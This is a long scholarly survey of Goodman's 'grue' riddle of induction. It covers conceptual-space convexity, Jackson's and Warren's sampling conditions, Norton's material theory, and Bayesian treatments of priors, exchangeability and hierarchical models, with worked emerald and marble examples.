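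Shane Steinert-Threlkeld and Jakub Szymanik offered an explanation in *Ease of learning explains semantic universals* (2020). They generated artificial systems of colour words, ranging from nearly convex to very scattered, and trained neural networks (programs that adjust themselves to fit examples) to name colours in each system. The networks learned a system more easily the closer it was to convex. Languages survive only if each generation learns them, so categories that are hard to learn would tend to disappear. But the networks received each colour as a position in CIELAB, and categories that are convex in that space are easy for them partly because they start from those coordinates. A network given a grue-speaker's coordinates should learn "grue" more easily than "green" once the examples include stones from both sides of *t*.

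This evidence concerns how people divide up the colours they see, not the colours of unexamined emeralds. Every answer in the World Color Survey also fits a reading of the colour word that switches at some later *t*. The results also do not show how widely to project. Many of the languages have a single word for green and blue together. Linguists call this category "grue" too, although it has nothing to do with dates. The category is convex, so "all emeralds are green or blue" passes the test as well as "all emeralds are green", and the first would still be true if every emerald first examined after *t* were blue.

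### Natural concepts as good design

In *What are natural concepts? A design perspective* (2020), Igor Douven and Gärdenfors gave a more general reason to expect convex concepts. They asked how an engineer would design a set of concepts for a creature with limited memory and limited time to learn. The set should be small enough to remember but detailed enough to be informative. These aims conflict because each new concept adds information but also takes up memory. Each concept should be learnable from a few examples and have a prototype that represents its members well and is easy to tell apart from other prototypes. Things under one concept should be as similar to each other as possible, and as different as possible from things under other concepts. Regier, Kay and Khetarpal had measured this for colours.

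Convex regions around well-spaced prototypes do well on all these counts. Someone with six colour words needs to remember only six points, but with randomly scattered categories they would have to memorize a name for every shade. This explains why a creature would want such concepts even if nothing in the world corresponded to them. The explanation is limited, however, because concepts that are easy to store and teach can still lead to false predictions. Our ancestors' concept of a fish, which included whales, was well designed by most of these standards, yet anyone who projected gills from cod to whales would have been wrong.

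### How much of science needs convex concepts?

In 2017 Gärdenfors and Andreas Stephens argued that induction produces "knowledge-what", which is knowledge of what the members of a category are characteristically like, and is not mainly about sentences of the form "all *F*s are *G*". People still believe that spiders have eight legs after seeing one that has lost a leg, even though that spider makes the sentence "all spiders have eight legs" false. Gärdenfors and Stephens model this knowledge as relations between regions in a conceptual space.

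Scorzato accepts much of this as an account of human thinking but doubts that it describes science, which tries to replace such knowledge with explicit statements. When precision matters, a biologist identifies an apple by its genes rather than by an intuitive sense of what apples are like. He thinks this replacement can never be complete, because even if every instrument displayed only a 0 or a 1, scientists would still have to assume that everyone recognizes the two symbols in the same way. So he keeps knowledge-what, and with it the demand for convexity, only for direct measurements and the small regions of uncertainty around them.

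This protects the demand from many counterexamples, since it no longer matters whether "mortal" or "apple" covers a convex region. But it also gives up the original claim that convexity separates projectible predicates from the rest. Scorzato thinks that claim was too strong, because physics relies on things nobody can measure, such as the wave function of a quark, and for these the choice of distance, and so of what is convex, is largely arbitrary. Scorzato also thinks it was too weak, because a theory can use only convex properties and still be absurd if it consists of a crude law and a long list of exceptions.

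The sentence "Emeralds first examined before *t* are green, and all other emeralds are blue" makes exactly the same predictions as "all emeralds are grue", but it uses only "green", "blue" and an ordinary division of time, each of which is convex. To exclude it, Gärdenfors would have to apply his test to every predicate that someone could build from the sentence, and then "fragile" and "mortal" would need their special diagrams again. Scorzato would instead count the exception as an extra assumption, which requires a measure of how complex a theory's assumptions are.

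## The view that knowledge of how the sample was taken decides

Nobody believes that "emeralds first examined before *t* are green, and all other emeralds are blue", even though each word in the sentence is suitable for induction. The mistake may therefore lie in the step from the examined emeralds to the rest. The examined emeralds are special in a way that matters for "grue", because they were examined before *t*. In "Grue" (1975), Frank Jackson argued that if we take such facts about the sample into account, we do not need to exclude any consistent predicate from induction.

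### Jackson's counterfactual condition

Jackson considered inferences from certain *F*s being *G* to other *F*s being *G*. The *F*s in the sample often share a further feature *H* that the others lack. In effect, his condition for such cases is that a sample in which every *F* is both *H* and *G* does not support the claim that *F*s lacking *H* are *G* if we know that the sampled *F*s would not have been *G* had they not been *H*. Schramm (2014) quotes and criticizes this condition in *Evidence, Hypothesis, and Grue*.

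For example, someone who has seen lobsters only on restaurant plates has seen only red ones. If she knows that they would not have been red uncooked, she cannot infer that lobsters in the sea are red. She can still infer that the next cooked lobster will be red. Similarly, someone who has seen only polished diamonds, all of which glinted, should not expect rough ones to glint. "Red" and "glints" are ordinary predicates, so these mistakes don't come from using invented words.

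The same reasoning applies to an emerald that a gemmologist examined before *t* and found to be green.

1. The emerald is green and was among the things examined before *t*, so it is grue.
2. If nobody had examined it before *t*, it would still have been green.
3. It would then have been green without anyone having examined it before *t*, so it would not have been grue.
4. So we know that the examined emeralds would not have been grue if nobody had examined them before *t*. By Jackson's condition, they do not support the claim that the other emeralds are grue.
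5. They would still have been green, so the condition does not prevent them from supporting "all emeralds are green".

In other circumstances the condition favours a predicate like "grue", such as one that applies to cooked things if they are red and to uncooked things if they are blue. Live European lobsters are blue and turn red when cooked, so every lobster that a fishmonger has cooked satisfies this predicate and would have satisfied it if he had left it raw. He can therefore project this predicate, but not "red", to the live lobsters in his tank. In *On projecting grue* (1976), John Moreland treats projectibility as a question about the ways in which a sample is random, and he similarly describes cases in which we should project "grue" instead of "green".

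### Would a grue-speaker accept the counterfactual?

Jackson's argument depends on the claim that the emerald would still have been green if nobody had examined it before *t*. Adina Roskies objected in 2008 that a defender of grue could say it would have been blue, and therefore still grue. She argued that any way of coming to know Jackson's counterfactual begs the question against this defender.

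Warren's *Gruesome Counterfactuals* answers that the symmetry between the two sides over definitions does not extend to this case. The statement that a stone would have been blue if nobody had examined it is a claim about how stones behave. A grue-speaker who differs from us only in vocabulary would agree with Jackson, and would say that the stone would have been bleen if nobody had examined it. Someone who disagrees must think that the colours of stones depend on whether people examine them. Warren thinks we can reject this on explanatory grounds, because our general theory of the natural world implies that colours do not depend on examination, and we did not derive that theory from this induction about emeralds.

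This is a good reply to anyone who relies only on Goodman's definitions. But nobody can check the colour of a stone without examining it, so any test result that fits our theory of colour also fits a theory on which unexamined stones are blue. We prefer our theory because it explains colours without this strange exception. Warren accepts that such a preference is part of explanatory reasoning in general, which Jackson's condition presupposes.

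Dorst's version of the objection requires different standards of similarity, not a different physics. On the usual account, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed, "if *A* had happened, *B* would have happened" is true if *B* happens in the possible situations most similar to ours in which *A* happens. A grue-speaker with different standards of similarity could then reject Jackson's counterfactual while agreeing with us about all the actual facts. Warren argues that such a speaker would no longer mean what we mean by "similar", and also asks what happens after *t*. Suppose *t* is the start of 2020, and this speaker has projected "grue". In January 2020 he deduces that a newly found emerald is blue, then looks at it and sees that it is green. He can't dispute the colour, because he is supposed to agree with us about the actual facts. His counterfactuals have misled him about something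 he can see. This argument counts only against versions of "grue" whose date has passed.

Schramm agrees with Jackson about the counterfactual but asks why it should affect what the evidence supports. He answers that accepting the evidence includes accepting the counterfactual. Someone who reports that an emerald is green means that it is green whether or not anyone has examined it. If we treat the report that it is grue in the same way, it implies that the stone would have been blue had nobody examined it before *t*. Nobody can consistently accept both reports in this sense, so the evidence can confirm at most one of the two hypotheses. This blocks Goodman's conclusion that anything confirms anything, but Schramm does not try to show that everyone must accept the report that the emerald is green.

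His requirement also seems too strict. Inspecting a photographic plate in daylight darkens it. The plate's darkness is still good evidence about what daylight does to plates, even though the plate would not have been dark if nobody had looked. Jackson's condition handles this case better, because it only stops us from projecting darkness to plates that have stayed in their boxes.

### Godfrey-Smith on confounding factors

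The philosopher of science Peter Godfrey-Smith holds that the quality of an induction depends on facts about the sample, whether or not the reasoner knows them. In *Online Papers*, he says that much, but not all, of the grue problem belongs with the familiar problems of confounding and bias in data analysis. A confounding factor is something other than the supposed cause that accounts for a pattern in the data. For instance, if coffee drinkers get lung cancer more often only because more of them smoke, smoking is the confounding factor.

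*Mind and Reality Lecture 16*, a set of lecture notes that follows Godfrey-Smith, quotes his remark that observed apples have been "affected, with respect to their grueness" by the observation. The notes compare this to a ruler whose miserable subjects become happy only while she is looking at them, and who therefore concludes that all her subjects are happy. Her attention changes the people themselves, whereas examining an apple changes only whether "grue" applies to it. But in both examples, observation affects whether something has the property, so the observed cases are a poor guide to the unobserved ones.

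In 2003 Godfrey-Smith proposed a form for good inductions, building on work by Jackson, Robert Pargetter and Alexis Burgess. We may infer that all *F*s are *G* from the fact that all observed *F*s are *G* only if there is no property *C* such that

- all the observed *F*s are *C*,
- some *F*s are not *C*, and
- the observed *F*s are *G* because they are *C*.

*C* must also be neither *G* nor a stronger or weaker version of *G*. In the lobster example, *C* is being cooked, and in the grue example, it is being examined before *t*.

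This form also excludes an inference that Jackson's original condition allowed. Emeroses are emeralds examined before *t* and roses examined later. Every emerose examined so far is green and would have been green if nobody had examined it, so Jackson's condition does not stop us from inferring that all emeroses are green. Godfrey-Smith can say that these emeroses are green because they are emeralds, whereas later emeroses will be roses. Jackson and Pargetter had already excluded this inference in 1980 by also requiring that the sampled things would still have been *F*s if nobody had examined them. The sampled emeroses fail this requirement because an emerald that nobody examined before *t* would not have been an emerose.

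Warren objects that Godfrey-Smith's form excludes too much. Suppose that a naturalist has seen thousands of crows, all black because their feathers are rich in melanin, but has never seen any of the few albino crows, which lack this pigment. Being rich in melanin then plays the part of *C*, so her inference that all crows are black counts as improper, even though she reasoned well and was unlucky. There is nearly always some explanation of why the observed *F*s are *G*, so the form would rule out nearly all inductions with false conclusions.

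### Warren's independence conditions

In 2023 Warren kept the idea that sampling must not affect the result, but dropped the search for an explanatory property *C*. He distinguished the method of choosing things from the method of testing them. His condition of *methodological independence* requires that the same things would be *F*, and the same *F*s would be *G*, whether or not these methods were used. Projecting "grue" fails this condition, because examining a green emerald before *t* makes it grue.

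Warren's condition of *partition independence* requires that the sampling method could have reached any of the *F*s if we had applied it differently and everything else had stayed as similar as possible. Someone who looks for emeralds only in North America will find that they are all in North America, but she cannot project this to all emeralds, because her method could not have reached the others. Warren allows a few exceptions, such as an emerald that has fallen into a black hole. He also requires a large enough sample and no outside evidence that the unsampled cases differ.

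Emeralds meet the condition of partition independence fairly well, since a stone that will in fact be dug up after *t* could have been dug up last year. Next year's apples are a problem for the condition, because nobody can pick them this year. Warren suggests that inductions about such things also rely on inference to the best explanation. Alternatively, he says, we can count ordinary changes of time and place as different applications of the same method. That would make the condition easier to meet, but we would still not know whether next year's apples will resemble this year's.

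Under suitable conditions, one can show why sampling works differently for "green" and "grue". Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, assume that every group of a given size is equally likely to be the sample, and that the intrinsic properties of things do not depend on which things are in the sample. Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 emerald-like stones, 700 green and 300 blue, and that a gemmologist examines 100 of them at random before *t*.

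| | Examined before *t* | Not examined before *t* |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stones | 100 | 900 |
| Expected number of green stones | 70 | 630 |
| Expected number of grue stones | 70 | 270 |
| Expected share that is grue | 70% | 30% |

The share of green stones in the sample is a good guide to the share among the rest, and both are 70%. The share of grue stones is a bad guide. For example, if all the stones are green, every stone in the sample is grue and none of the rest are. This result does not depend on our vocabulary, but it does depend on the assumptions that sampling leaves colours unchanged and that the sample is chosen at random from all the stones.

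Thorn and Schurz consider independence necessary but not sufficient for projection. To show that it is not sufficient, they use a kind of predicate that goes back to Israel Scheffler (1963). Suppose that no two emeralds have exactly the same weight and shape. We can define a predicate that applies to anything with the exact weight and shape of one of the examined emeralds, and also to anything blue. Each examined emerald satisfies it and would have done so if nobody had examined it. But if all emeralds satisfy it, the rest are blue. Goodman's undated marbles raise the same problem, because the first ninety-nine would have been red and distinct from *a*100 even if nobody had drawn them, so they would still have been "S".

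Warren deals with such cases by adding a condition on the reasoner's beliefs. We may not project a predicate if our evidence that it applies to the sample rests on another predicate that we know we cannot project. This rules out projecting "S", because we know that a marble is "S" partly by knowing that it is not *a*100, and we know we cannot project "is not *a*100" to marble *a*100.

Wolfgang Freitag defended a related condition in 2016. Dorst objected that whether one belief depends on another varies with the reasoner's language. *Why Doxastic Dependence Defeats Grue* (2019) replies that Dorst's argument is inconclusive and rests on a misunderstanding of the kind of dependence involved. Thorn and Schurz then devised a case that does not depend on the reasoner's language. Tamara knows what green and blue things look like, but she can currently identify colours only with a sensor that detects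 whether things are grue. She does not know the date. The sensor shows that all the emeralds in her sample are grue. She then learns that it is now *t*, and infers that she examined them before *t* and that they are green. Her belief that they are green rests on her belief that they were examined before *t*, which is a property she cannot project. Under Freitag's condition, she should therefore project "grue" instead of "green", which seems clearly wrong. Warren's requirement of methodological independence would stop her from projecting "grue", but his condition on beliefs would also stop her from projecting "green". This would leave her with no prediction, although she knows everything about these emeralds that an ordinary gemmologist would.

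### Norton's material theory

Norton would expect any general rule to run into cases like this. In "A Material Theory of Induction" (2003), he argued that facts about the domain license inductive inferences, and that no universal rule does. For example, if some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, we can infer that all samples do, because bismuth is a chemical element and samples of an element generally share their physical properties. We cannot infer that all wax melts at 91 °C because some samples do, even though the inference has the same form, since "wax" covers many different mixtures.

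Facts about minerals likewise license some inferences and not others. Samples of one mineral share a crystal structure and have much the same chemical composition, so a few pieces of beryl are a good guide to the hardness of the rest, but a poor guide to their colour, which depends on traces of other elements. To project "green", we need the narrower fact that beryl with enough chromium is generally green. No such fact licenses projecting "grue". Norton therefore thinks the riddle refutes only theories that ignore such facts, like the rule that projects any predicate from some *A*s to all *A*s.

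Jackson's counterfactual, that an emerald's colour does not depend on whether anyone examines it, can be one of these facts. The material theory also explains why a general rule has been so hard to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* says that the question of what distinguishes good inductions from bad ones "seems to have no rewarding general answer", which is what we should expect if Norton is right.

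### The charge of regress

Chemists learned by induction that samples of an element share their properties. On Norton's theory, some further fact must have licensed that induction. Perhaps it was a fact about atoms, but scientists also learned about atoms by induction. It seems that this series of facts must go on forever, stop at a fact that nothing licenses, or return to where it started.

Norton replies that this differs from the circle Hume described. Hume's circle arises when one general principle must be used to justify itself, whereas each induction in chemistry or physics draws on different facts. He later compared the sciences to an arch, whose stones hold one another up although none could stay in place alone. The comparison describes a mature science well. The melting point of bismuth, the theory of atoms and the behaviour of thermometers support one another, and a mistake about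 one would probably cause trouble elsewhere.

It is less clear what licensed inductions when scientists knew little about a subject. In 1912 the astronomer Henrietta Leavitt reported that among 25 stars in the Small Magellanic Cloud that vary regularly in brightness, the brighter ones took longer to complete a cycle. She knew the stars were at about the same distance from Earth, so she could compare their true brightness. But nobody yet understood why such stars, now known as Cepheids, vary, and astronomers knew little to suggest that Cepheids elsewhere would follow the same relation between brightness and period. They used it to measure distances anyway. In 1952 Walter Baade announced that there are two types of Cepheid with different relations, which roughly doubled the estimated distance to the Andromeda galaxy. Norton could say that the original induction was risky because astronomers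 knew so little. But if it was still reasonable, some of its support must have come from something other than known facts about Cepheids.

A defender of the material theory might reply that a fact can license an induction even if nobody knows it. Warren similarly says that if his own conditions are true, an animal that has never thought about sampling can still be warranted in what it expects. Like Kornblith's appeal to reliable methods, this reply does not help someone who wants to know, before *t*, whether the conditions hold. Warren thinks that demanding an answer without any circularity takes us back from the new riddle to Hume's problem.

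However, Goodman's problem also arises for Norton's arch. A defender of grue could build an arch from the grue-like rivals of our generalizations about gems, light and atoms, and it would stand as firmly as ours. If we are right, before *t*, to prefer our arch, the reason cannot be only that its parts fit together and agree with what people have observed.

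## The Bayesian view that the prior decides

Bayesians look for the reason to prefer "green" over "grue" in the probabilities that a reasoner assigns before seeing the evidence. They grant that green emeralds support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". On their view, a careful reasoner still expects green because she thought the grue hypothesis far less probable to begin with. They then have to say where these prior probabilities come from and whether everyone ought to share them.

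### Why the evidence leaves the ratio unchanged

Bayes' theorem, named after the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, relates the probability of a hypothesis *H* after some evidence *E* to its probability before:

P(*H* given *E*) = P(*E* given *H*) × P(*H*) ÷ P(*E*)

Here P(*H*) is the prior, and P(*E* given *H*), the likelihood, is the probability of finding *E* if *H* is true. P(*E*) is the average likelihood of all the hypotheses under consideration, weighted by their priors. A reasoner who learns *E* adopts P(*H* given *E*) as her new probability for *H*. So a hypothesis becomes more probable if its likelihood is greater than P(*E*).

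Suppose a gemmologist picks out stones she knows to be emeralds, examines them before *t* and finds them all green. If all emeralds are green, she was certain to find this, so the likelihood is 1. The likelihood is also 1 if all emeralds are grue, because an emerald examined before *t* is grue only if it is green. The ratio between the probabilities of the two hypotheses therefore does not change. The table adds a third hypothesis, on which each emerald is green or blue as if by the toss of a fair coin.

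| Hypothesis | Prior | After 10 green emeralds | After 20 green emeralds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All emeralds are green | 10% | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| All emeralds are grue | 0.1% | 0.98% | 0.99% |
| Each colour is a coin toss | 89.9% | 0.86% | under 0.001% |

The evidence all but eliminates the coin hypothesis, and the probabilities of the other two rise almost tenfold. But the green hypothesis is still a hundred times as probable as the grue one, as it was at the start. If the gemmologist had given each of them 5%, she would have ended with nearly 50% for each, and no number of emeralds examined before *t* would have made one more probable than the other.

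In *No Model, No Inference*, the philosopher of science Elliott Sober uses this result to argue against Goodman's claim that instances confirm the green hypothesis but not the grue one. If confirming a hypothesis means raising its probability, the emeralds confirm both. Whether they confirm the green hypothesis *more* depends on how we measure the rise. If we divide the new probability by the old one, the rise is the same for both hypotheses. If we subtract the old probability from the new one, as Sober prefers, the first ten emeralds add 88 percentage points to the probability of the green hypothesis and less than one to that of the grue hypothesis, but only because the green hypothesis had the higher prior.

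### Generalizations and predictions

Goodman also assumed that evidence confirms a generalization only if it makes the next case more likely to fit. Sober argues that these can come apart. Suppose someone fills an urn with 1,000 balls taken at random from a source that is half green and half red. We draw 250 balls without putting any back, and all are green. "Every ball in the urn is green" is now far more probable than before, because there are 250 fewer balls that could make it false. Yet the next ball is as likely to be red as green, since chance alone decided the colour of each. (In Sober's own version the balls go back into the urn, which raises the chance of another green ball slightly above one half, because a ball we have already seen may come up again.)

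If all the balls are green, that is an accident, so Sober concludes that instances can confirm accidental generalizations as well as lawlike ones. Similarly, finding one third son in a room makes it more probable that all the men there are third sons, simply because one fewer man is left to check. Goodman could accept this, because he used "confirm" for support that extends to unexamined cases, which the evidence from the urn does not provide. In the passage Sober quotes, Goodman says that the third son does not confirm the generalization, because finding him does not make it more credible that the *other* men are third sons.

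So what makes green emeralds today raise the probability of a green one tomorrow? By the rules of probability, they do so if and only if the two are positively correlated:

P(*E* and the next is green) > P(*E*) × P(the next is green)

Even then, blue may still be more likely than green. If the evidence raises the probability of green from 20% to 40%, and blue is the only alternative, the probability of blue is still 60%. If emeralds might also have been red, finding green ones could make both green and blue more probable and red less probable. John Earman looked for a Bayesian sense of "projectible" in which the green and grue hypotheses cannot both be projectible. *Earman on the Projectibility of Grue* (2022) argues that he overlooked an important sense, which connects projectibility to lawlikeness as Goodman intended.

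Sober thinks the correlation has to come from beliefs about the world, much like Norton's fact about gems. His example is the belief that emeralds share a microstructure that determines their colour. He does not think a prior alone can supply the correlation. An objective prior would require a chance process that selected the laws of nature, and he thinks there was no such process. A subjective prior only reflects what somebody finds plausible. He thinks it is a mistake to look for a reason that rests on past experience and pure reasoning alone, and he may be right that there is none. But people had to learn about microstructure by induction, as with Norton's fact, and a Bayesian still needs to know which prior allowed them to learn it.

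### Indifference over colours, and over grue and bleen

An old proposal is to give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. Neth (2026), in *Gruesome predictions*, shows that the result depends on which possibilities we choose. Take two emeralds, each green (G) or blue (B). If we give the four sequences GG, GB, BG and BB equal probabilities, as in Bradley's example, seeing one emerald teaches us nothing about the other. The same holds for longer series, as the logician George Boole noted in 1854. Even after ninety-nine green emeralds, the hundredth is as likely to be blue as green.

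Bayes and Carnap favoured giving each possible total of green and blue emeralds the same probability. With two emeralds, the totals are both green, both blue, and one of each, so each gets 1/3. The mixed total can occur in two orders, so GB and BG get 1/6 each, while GG and BB get 1/3 each. Bradley favoured these priors, under which a green first emerald raises the probability that the second is green from 1/2 to 2/3.

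For a longer series, this method gives Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. If *k* of the *n* emeralds observed so far are green, the next is green with probability (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If all of the first hundred are green, the probability is 101/102, or about 99%.

The same method gives the opposite priors when applied to grue and bleen, with *t* falling between the two observations. Both emeralds are grue in the sequence GB, both are bleen in BG, and there is one of each in GG and BB. Giving each possible number of grue emeralds the same probability assigns 1/3 each to GB and BG, and 1/6 each to GG and BB. A first green emerald then lowers the probability that the second is green from 1/2 to 1/3.

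This prior favours neither colour, since the first emerald is as likely to be green as blue. Its predictions also get worse with more evidence. If *t* falls after the hundredth emerald and all hundred are green, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 101/102 that the next emerald is grue, and therefore blue, so the chance that it is green is only about 1%. Someone who knows nothing about emeralds is as ignorant of how many are grue as of what colours they are.

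### Exchangeability and what a person projects

A person's probabilities for a series of observations are exchangeable if any two sequences with the same number of greens are equally probable, regardless of order. With only two emeralds, both of the priors based on totals are exchangeable, because each makes GB and BG equally probable. Neth shows that with three emeralds, the prior based on grue and bleen is not exchangeable. If *t* falls after the first emerald, this prior gives GBB a probability of 1/4 and BBG only 1/12, although each contains one green emerald.

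That prior is exchangeable in grue and bleen instead, unlike the prior based on totals of green and blue. The prior that gives every sequence the same probability is exchangeable in both vocabularies. Neth calls it the "Hume point", since anyone who starts with it learns nothing from experience.

Bruno de Finetti proved that someone whose probabilities for an endless series are exchangeable in green and blue reasons as if every emerald had the same unknown chance of being green and she were estimating that chance from the results. She need not believe that such chances exist. She must also be certain that the share of green emeralds will settle at some value and that her predictions will approach it. Skyrms (2014), in *Grades of Inductive Skepticism*, concludes that nobody with exchangeable degrees of belief can be an inductive sceptic. A person at the Hume point satisfies this only because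 she is already certain that the share will be one half.

Brian Skyrms applied these ideas to Goodman's riddle in "Bayesian Projectibility" (1994). On his account, a person's probabilities determine which predicates are projectible for that person. If someone's probabilities are exchangeable for green and blue, and observing green emeralds raises her probability of finding more, then "green" is projectible for her. "Grue" is projectible for someone whose probabilities for grue and bleen follow the same pattern. Skyrms thought Goodman was broadly right to base judgments of projectibility on earlier judgments and on how the resulting projections had turned out.

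Other symmetries allow people to learn other patterns, such as the red ball at every third toss of Goodman's ball-tossing machine. Laplace's rule ignores order, so even after a million tosses it would give "non-red, non-red, red" a probability of only about 0.15. Someone whose probabilities are exchangeable for *triples* of tosses would soon expect the pattern to continue. For Skyrms, each person decides what counts as repeating the same experiment, and judgments of projectibility enter through that decision.

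Suppes, in *Learning and Projectibility*, objects that symmetries of this sort are rare outside designed experiments. Animals live among predators and prey whose behaviour changes, so ignoring order can be disastrous. After 1,000 green results and then 20 blue ones, Laplace's rule still gives a 98% probability that the next result will be green. Suppes would rather measure the projectibility of ways of learning than of predicates. Each way of learning starts with a score of 0.5, and after every prediction the score moves a fixed fraction of the distance towards 1 if the prediction was right, or towards 0 if it was wrong. Recent results therefore count for more than old ones. This is a sensible way to keep up with a changing environment, but before *t* it gives the same score to a learner who will switch to predicting blue at *t* and to one who will not. Suppes thinks animals need not worry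 about this because they never consider predicates like "grue".

### Can a prior be unreasonable?

If projectibility is relative to a person's probabilities, someone who projects "grue" makes no mistake that Skyrms can identify. In *The subjective Bayesian answer to the problem of induction*, Schwarz considers this a surrender to scepticism. A person may start out confident that she will see a hundred black ravens and then a white one. After seeing a hundred black ravens, she will expect a white one, and she breaks no rule of probability. For Schwarz, the problem of induction is to explain why she is irrational.

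It also does not help that exchangeable reasoners eventually learn the true frequencies. Suppose someone reasons exchangeably about grue and bleen, initially favoring neither, and has seen a hundred green emeralds before *t*. He will also correct himself, because each green emerald after *t* counts as bleen. But he needs to see 101 of them before he considers the next emerald more likely to be green than blue, and before *t* he is as confident as anyone that experience will confirm his predictions.

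Schwarz does see a practical use for symmetry. A thousand ravens, each black or white, can form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different sequences, and no creature could store a separate probability for each. A creature whose probabilities are exchangeable needs to store only a few numbers. This may explain why people's expectations have some symmetry, but exchangeability in grue-like predicates would save just as much memory.

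Neth's *Random Emeralds* gives a reason to prefer exchangeability in green and blue. Suppose you are about to draw two emeralds at random, and an angel tells you that one is green and the other blue. You have no reason to expect the green one first. In general, if you sample at random and the emeralds' colours are no evidence of when you will observe them, your probabilities must be exchangeable in green and blue.

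This limits the prior of the grue hypothesis. Suppose you will observe ten emeralds and *t* falls after the fifth. If all are grue, you will see five green emeralds followed by five blue ones. There are 252 ways to order five of each, all equally probable, so the prior of the grue hypothesis cannot exceed 1/252. With twenty emeralds and the same *t*, the limit is 1/15,504. "All emeralds are green" has no such limit, because ten green emeralds can come in only one order of colours.

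A grue-speaker cannot simply make the same argument for grue and bleen. For two emeralds, exchangeability in grue and bleen would require "both green" and "both blue" to be equally probable, and random sampling does not require this. Suppose you think both are blue with 60% probability and both are green with 40%. If you learn that a particular stone is grue, you should think it more likely that you will observe it second, since a blue stone is grue only if it comes second. So whether a stone is grue can be evidence about when you will observe it, whichever vocabulary you use.

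Still, a low prior for the grue hypothesis does not by itself give you a reason to expect green. If you are certain that exactly five of the ten emeralds are green, the grue hypothesis has a prior of 1/252. But if the first five are green, you must conclude that the rest are blue, because you gave "all emeralds are green" a prior of 0. Neth states the condition for the green hypothesis to have the higher prior. In this example, you must consider ten green emeralds more than 1/252 times as probable as exactly five. Nearly everyone would meet that condition, though random sampling does not require it. The argument also depends on the belief that colour is independent of the time of observation. Neth says little about what grounds this belief and suggests that it may be "just how we roll".

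### Fitelson on confirmation and belief

Branden Fitelson argued in 2008 that Goodman's argument relies on a doubtful step from confirmation to what someone should believe. He compared it to a complaint about classical logic, in which a contradiction entails every statement. Some logicians find this absurd, since people who discover an inconsistency in their beliefs should not go on to believe everything. But entailment is a relation between statements, and it leads to that advice only if we add a bridge principle, such as "believe whatever your beliefs entail". The complaint refutes this principle, not classical logic, because it is often better to give up one of the inconsistent beliefs.

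Similarly, "green emeralds confirm the grue hypothesis" states a relation within a theory of confirmation. We need another bridge principle to conclude that a gemmologist's emeralds give her reason to believe the hypothesis. Under the traditional one, the requirement of total evidence, we should assess support relative to everything a person knows.

Fitelson argued that Bayesians cannot accept this bridge. The gemmologist already knows that the emeralds she has examined are green, so that fact has probability 1 relative to everything she knows. By Bayes' theorem, learning something that already has probability 1 changes no other probability. Her emeralds would then not support even "all emeralds are green". Bayesians call this the problem of old evidence. Calculating as if she did not yet know the colours would avoid this result, but the calculation would no longer use her total evidence.

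*In Banff* (2007), a blog post about a talk in which Fitelson presented the argument, agrees with him but reasonably adds that anyone who rejects a bridge principle must find another way to explain how the two sides are connected. Fitelson's argument protects formal theories of confirmation from a quick refutation, but Goodman wanted an account of the inferences people accept, and the gemmologist still has to decide which colour to expect. Fitelson recognized that if she relies on a low prior for grue, this may look like mere "a priori" prejudice expressed in Bayesian terms.

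### Huemer's appeal to explanatory priority

In "Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic" (2009), Michael Huemer tried to show that the right prior is more than a prejudice. He kept the idea of treating possibilities alike but applied it to the quantities that explain the others. Suppose a train travels 100 miles at a steady speed of between 50 and 100 miles an hour, and so takes between one and two hours. If we treat equal ranges of speed alike, the chance that it travels at less than 75 miles an hour is 1/2. If we treat equal ranges of time alike, the chance is 2/3. Under Huemer's principle, we should use speed, because the speed explains how long the journey takes and not the other way round.

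The chance *x* that an emerald is green explains the sequence of colours we observe. Huemer's principle therefore gives a reason to treat all values of *x* from 0 to 1 alike, instead of giving each sequence a probability of 1/4. The probability of GG is then the average of *x*², which is 1/3, and the probability of GB is the average of *x*(1 − *x*), which is 1/6. Treating totals of green and blue alike gives the same figures.

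Bradley, who adapted this approach, needed naturalness to exclude laws about the chance of being *grue*. Without it, a defender of grue can treat all values of that chance alike and reverse the result. Huemer could answer that such a chance cannot be basic, because whatever gives a stone its colour acts long before anyone examines it. That is very plausible, but it is a belief about what explains what. A reasoner with no evidence needs a prior for that belief too, so the riddle arises again for priors over explanations.

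Treating all chances alike also gives much more support to single predictions than to laws. After a hundred green emeralds, the next is green with probability 101/102, but the probability that the next million are all green is 101/1,000,101, or about one in ten thousand. If the supply of emeralds were endless, the probability that all are green would be 0 whatever anyone observed. A Bayesian can avoid this by assigning a positive probability to a chance of exactly 100%, but that is a further choice of prior.

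### Learning part of the prior from other bags

A reasoner may also have learned part of her prior from similar cases. Charles Kemp, Amy Perfors and Joshua Tenenbaum modelled this in "Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models" (2007), which builds on Goodman's overhypotheses about bags of marbles. A hierarchical model assigns probabilities on more than one level. Here, the lower level covers the colours in a particular bag, and the upper level covers how mixed the colours in a bag tend to be.

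A simplified version has two overhypotheses, each with a prior of 1/2. Under the *uniform* one, each bag contains marbles of a single colour, equally likely to be red or blue. Under the *mixed* one, a separate coin toss decides each marble's colour. We draw four marbles from each of three bags and get four red from the first, four blue from the second and four red from the third.

1. On the uniform overhypothesis, each bag's result has a probability of 1/2, so the three together have a probability of 1/8.
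2. On the mixed overhypothesis, each of the twelve marbles has a probability of 1/2, so together they have a probability of 1/4,096.
3. The uniform overhypothesis is now 512 times as probable as the mixed one.
4. We draw one red marble from a fresh bag. Both overhypotheses gave this a probability of 1/2, so the ratio stays the same.
5. The next marble from that bag is red with a probability of 512/513 × 1 + 1/513 × 1/2, or about 99.9%.

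The figure in the last step would have been 75% without the three earlier bags, and 50% if any of them had contained both colours.

Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum replaced the two overhypotheses with a continuous scale, α, which measures how mixed the bags tend to be. A second parameter, β, is the share of red marbles overall. Given α and β, if *k* of the *n* marbles drawn from a bag are red, the next is red with probability (*k* + αβ)/(*n* + α). If β is 1/2 and we have drawn a single red marble, this is about 95% when α is 0.1 and about 55% when α is 10. The model estimates α and β from the earlier bags, and can do so separately for several features. If the marbles in each bag match in colour but vary in size, it estimates a low α for colour and a high α for size. Given one large red marble from a new bag, it predicts more red marbles of various sizes.

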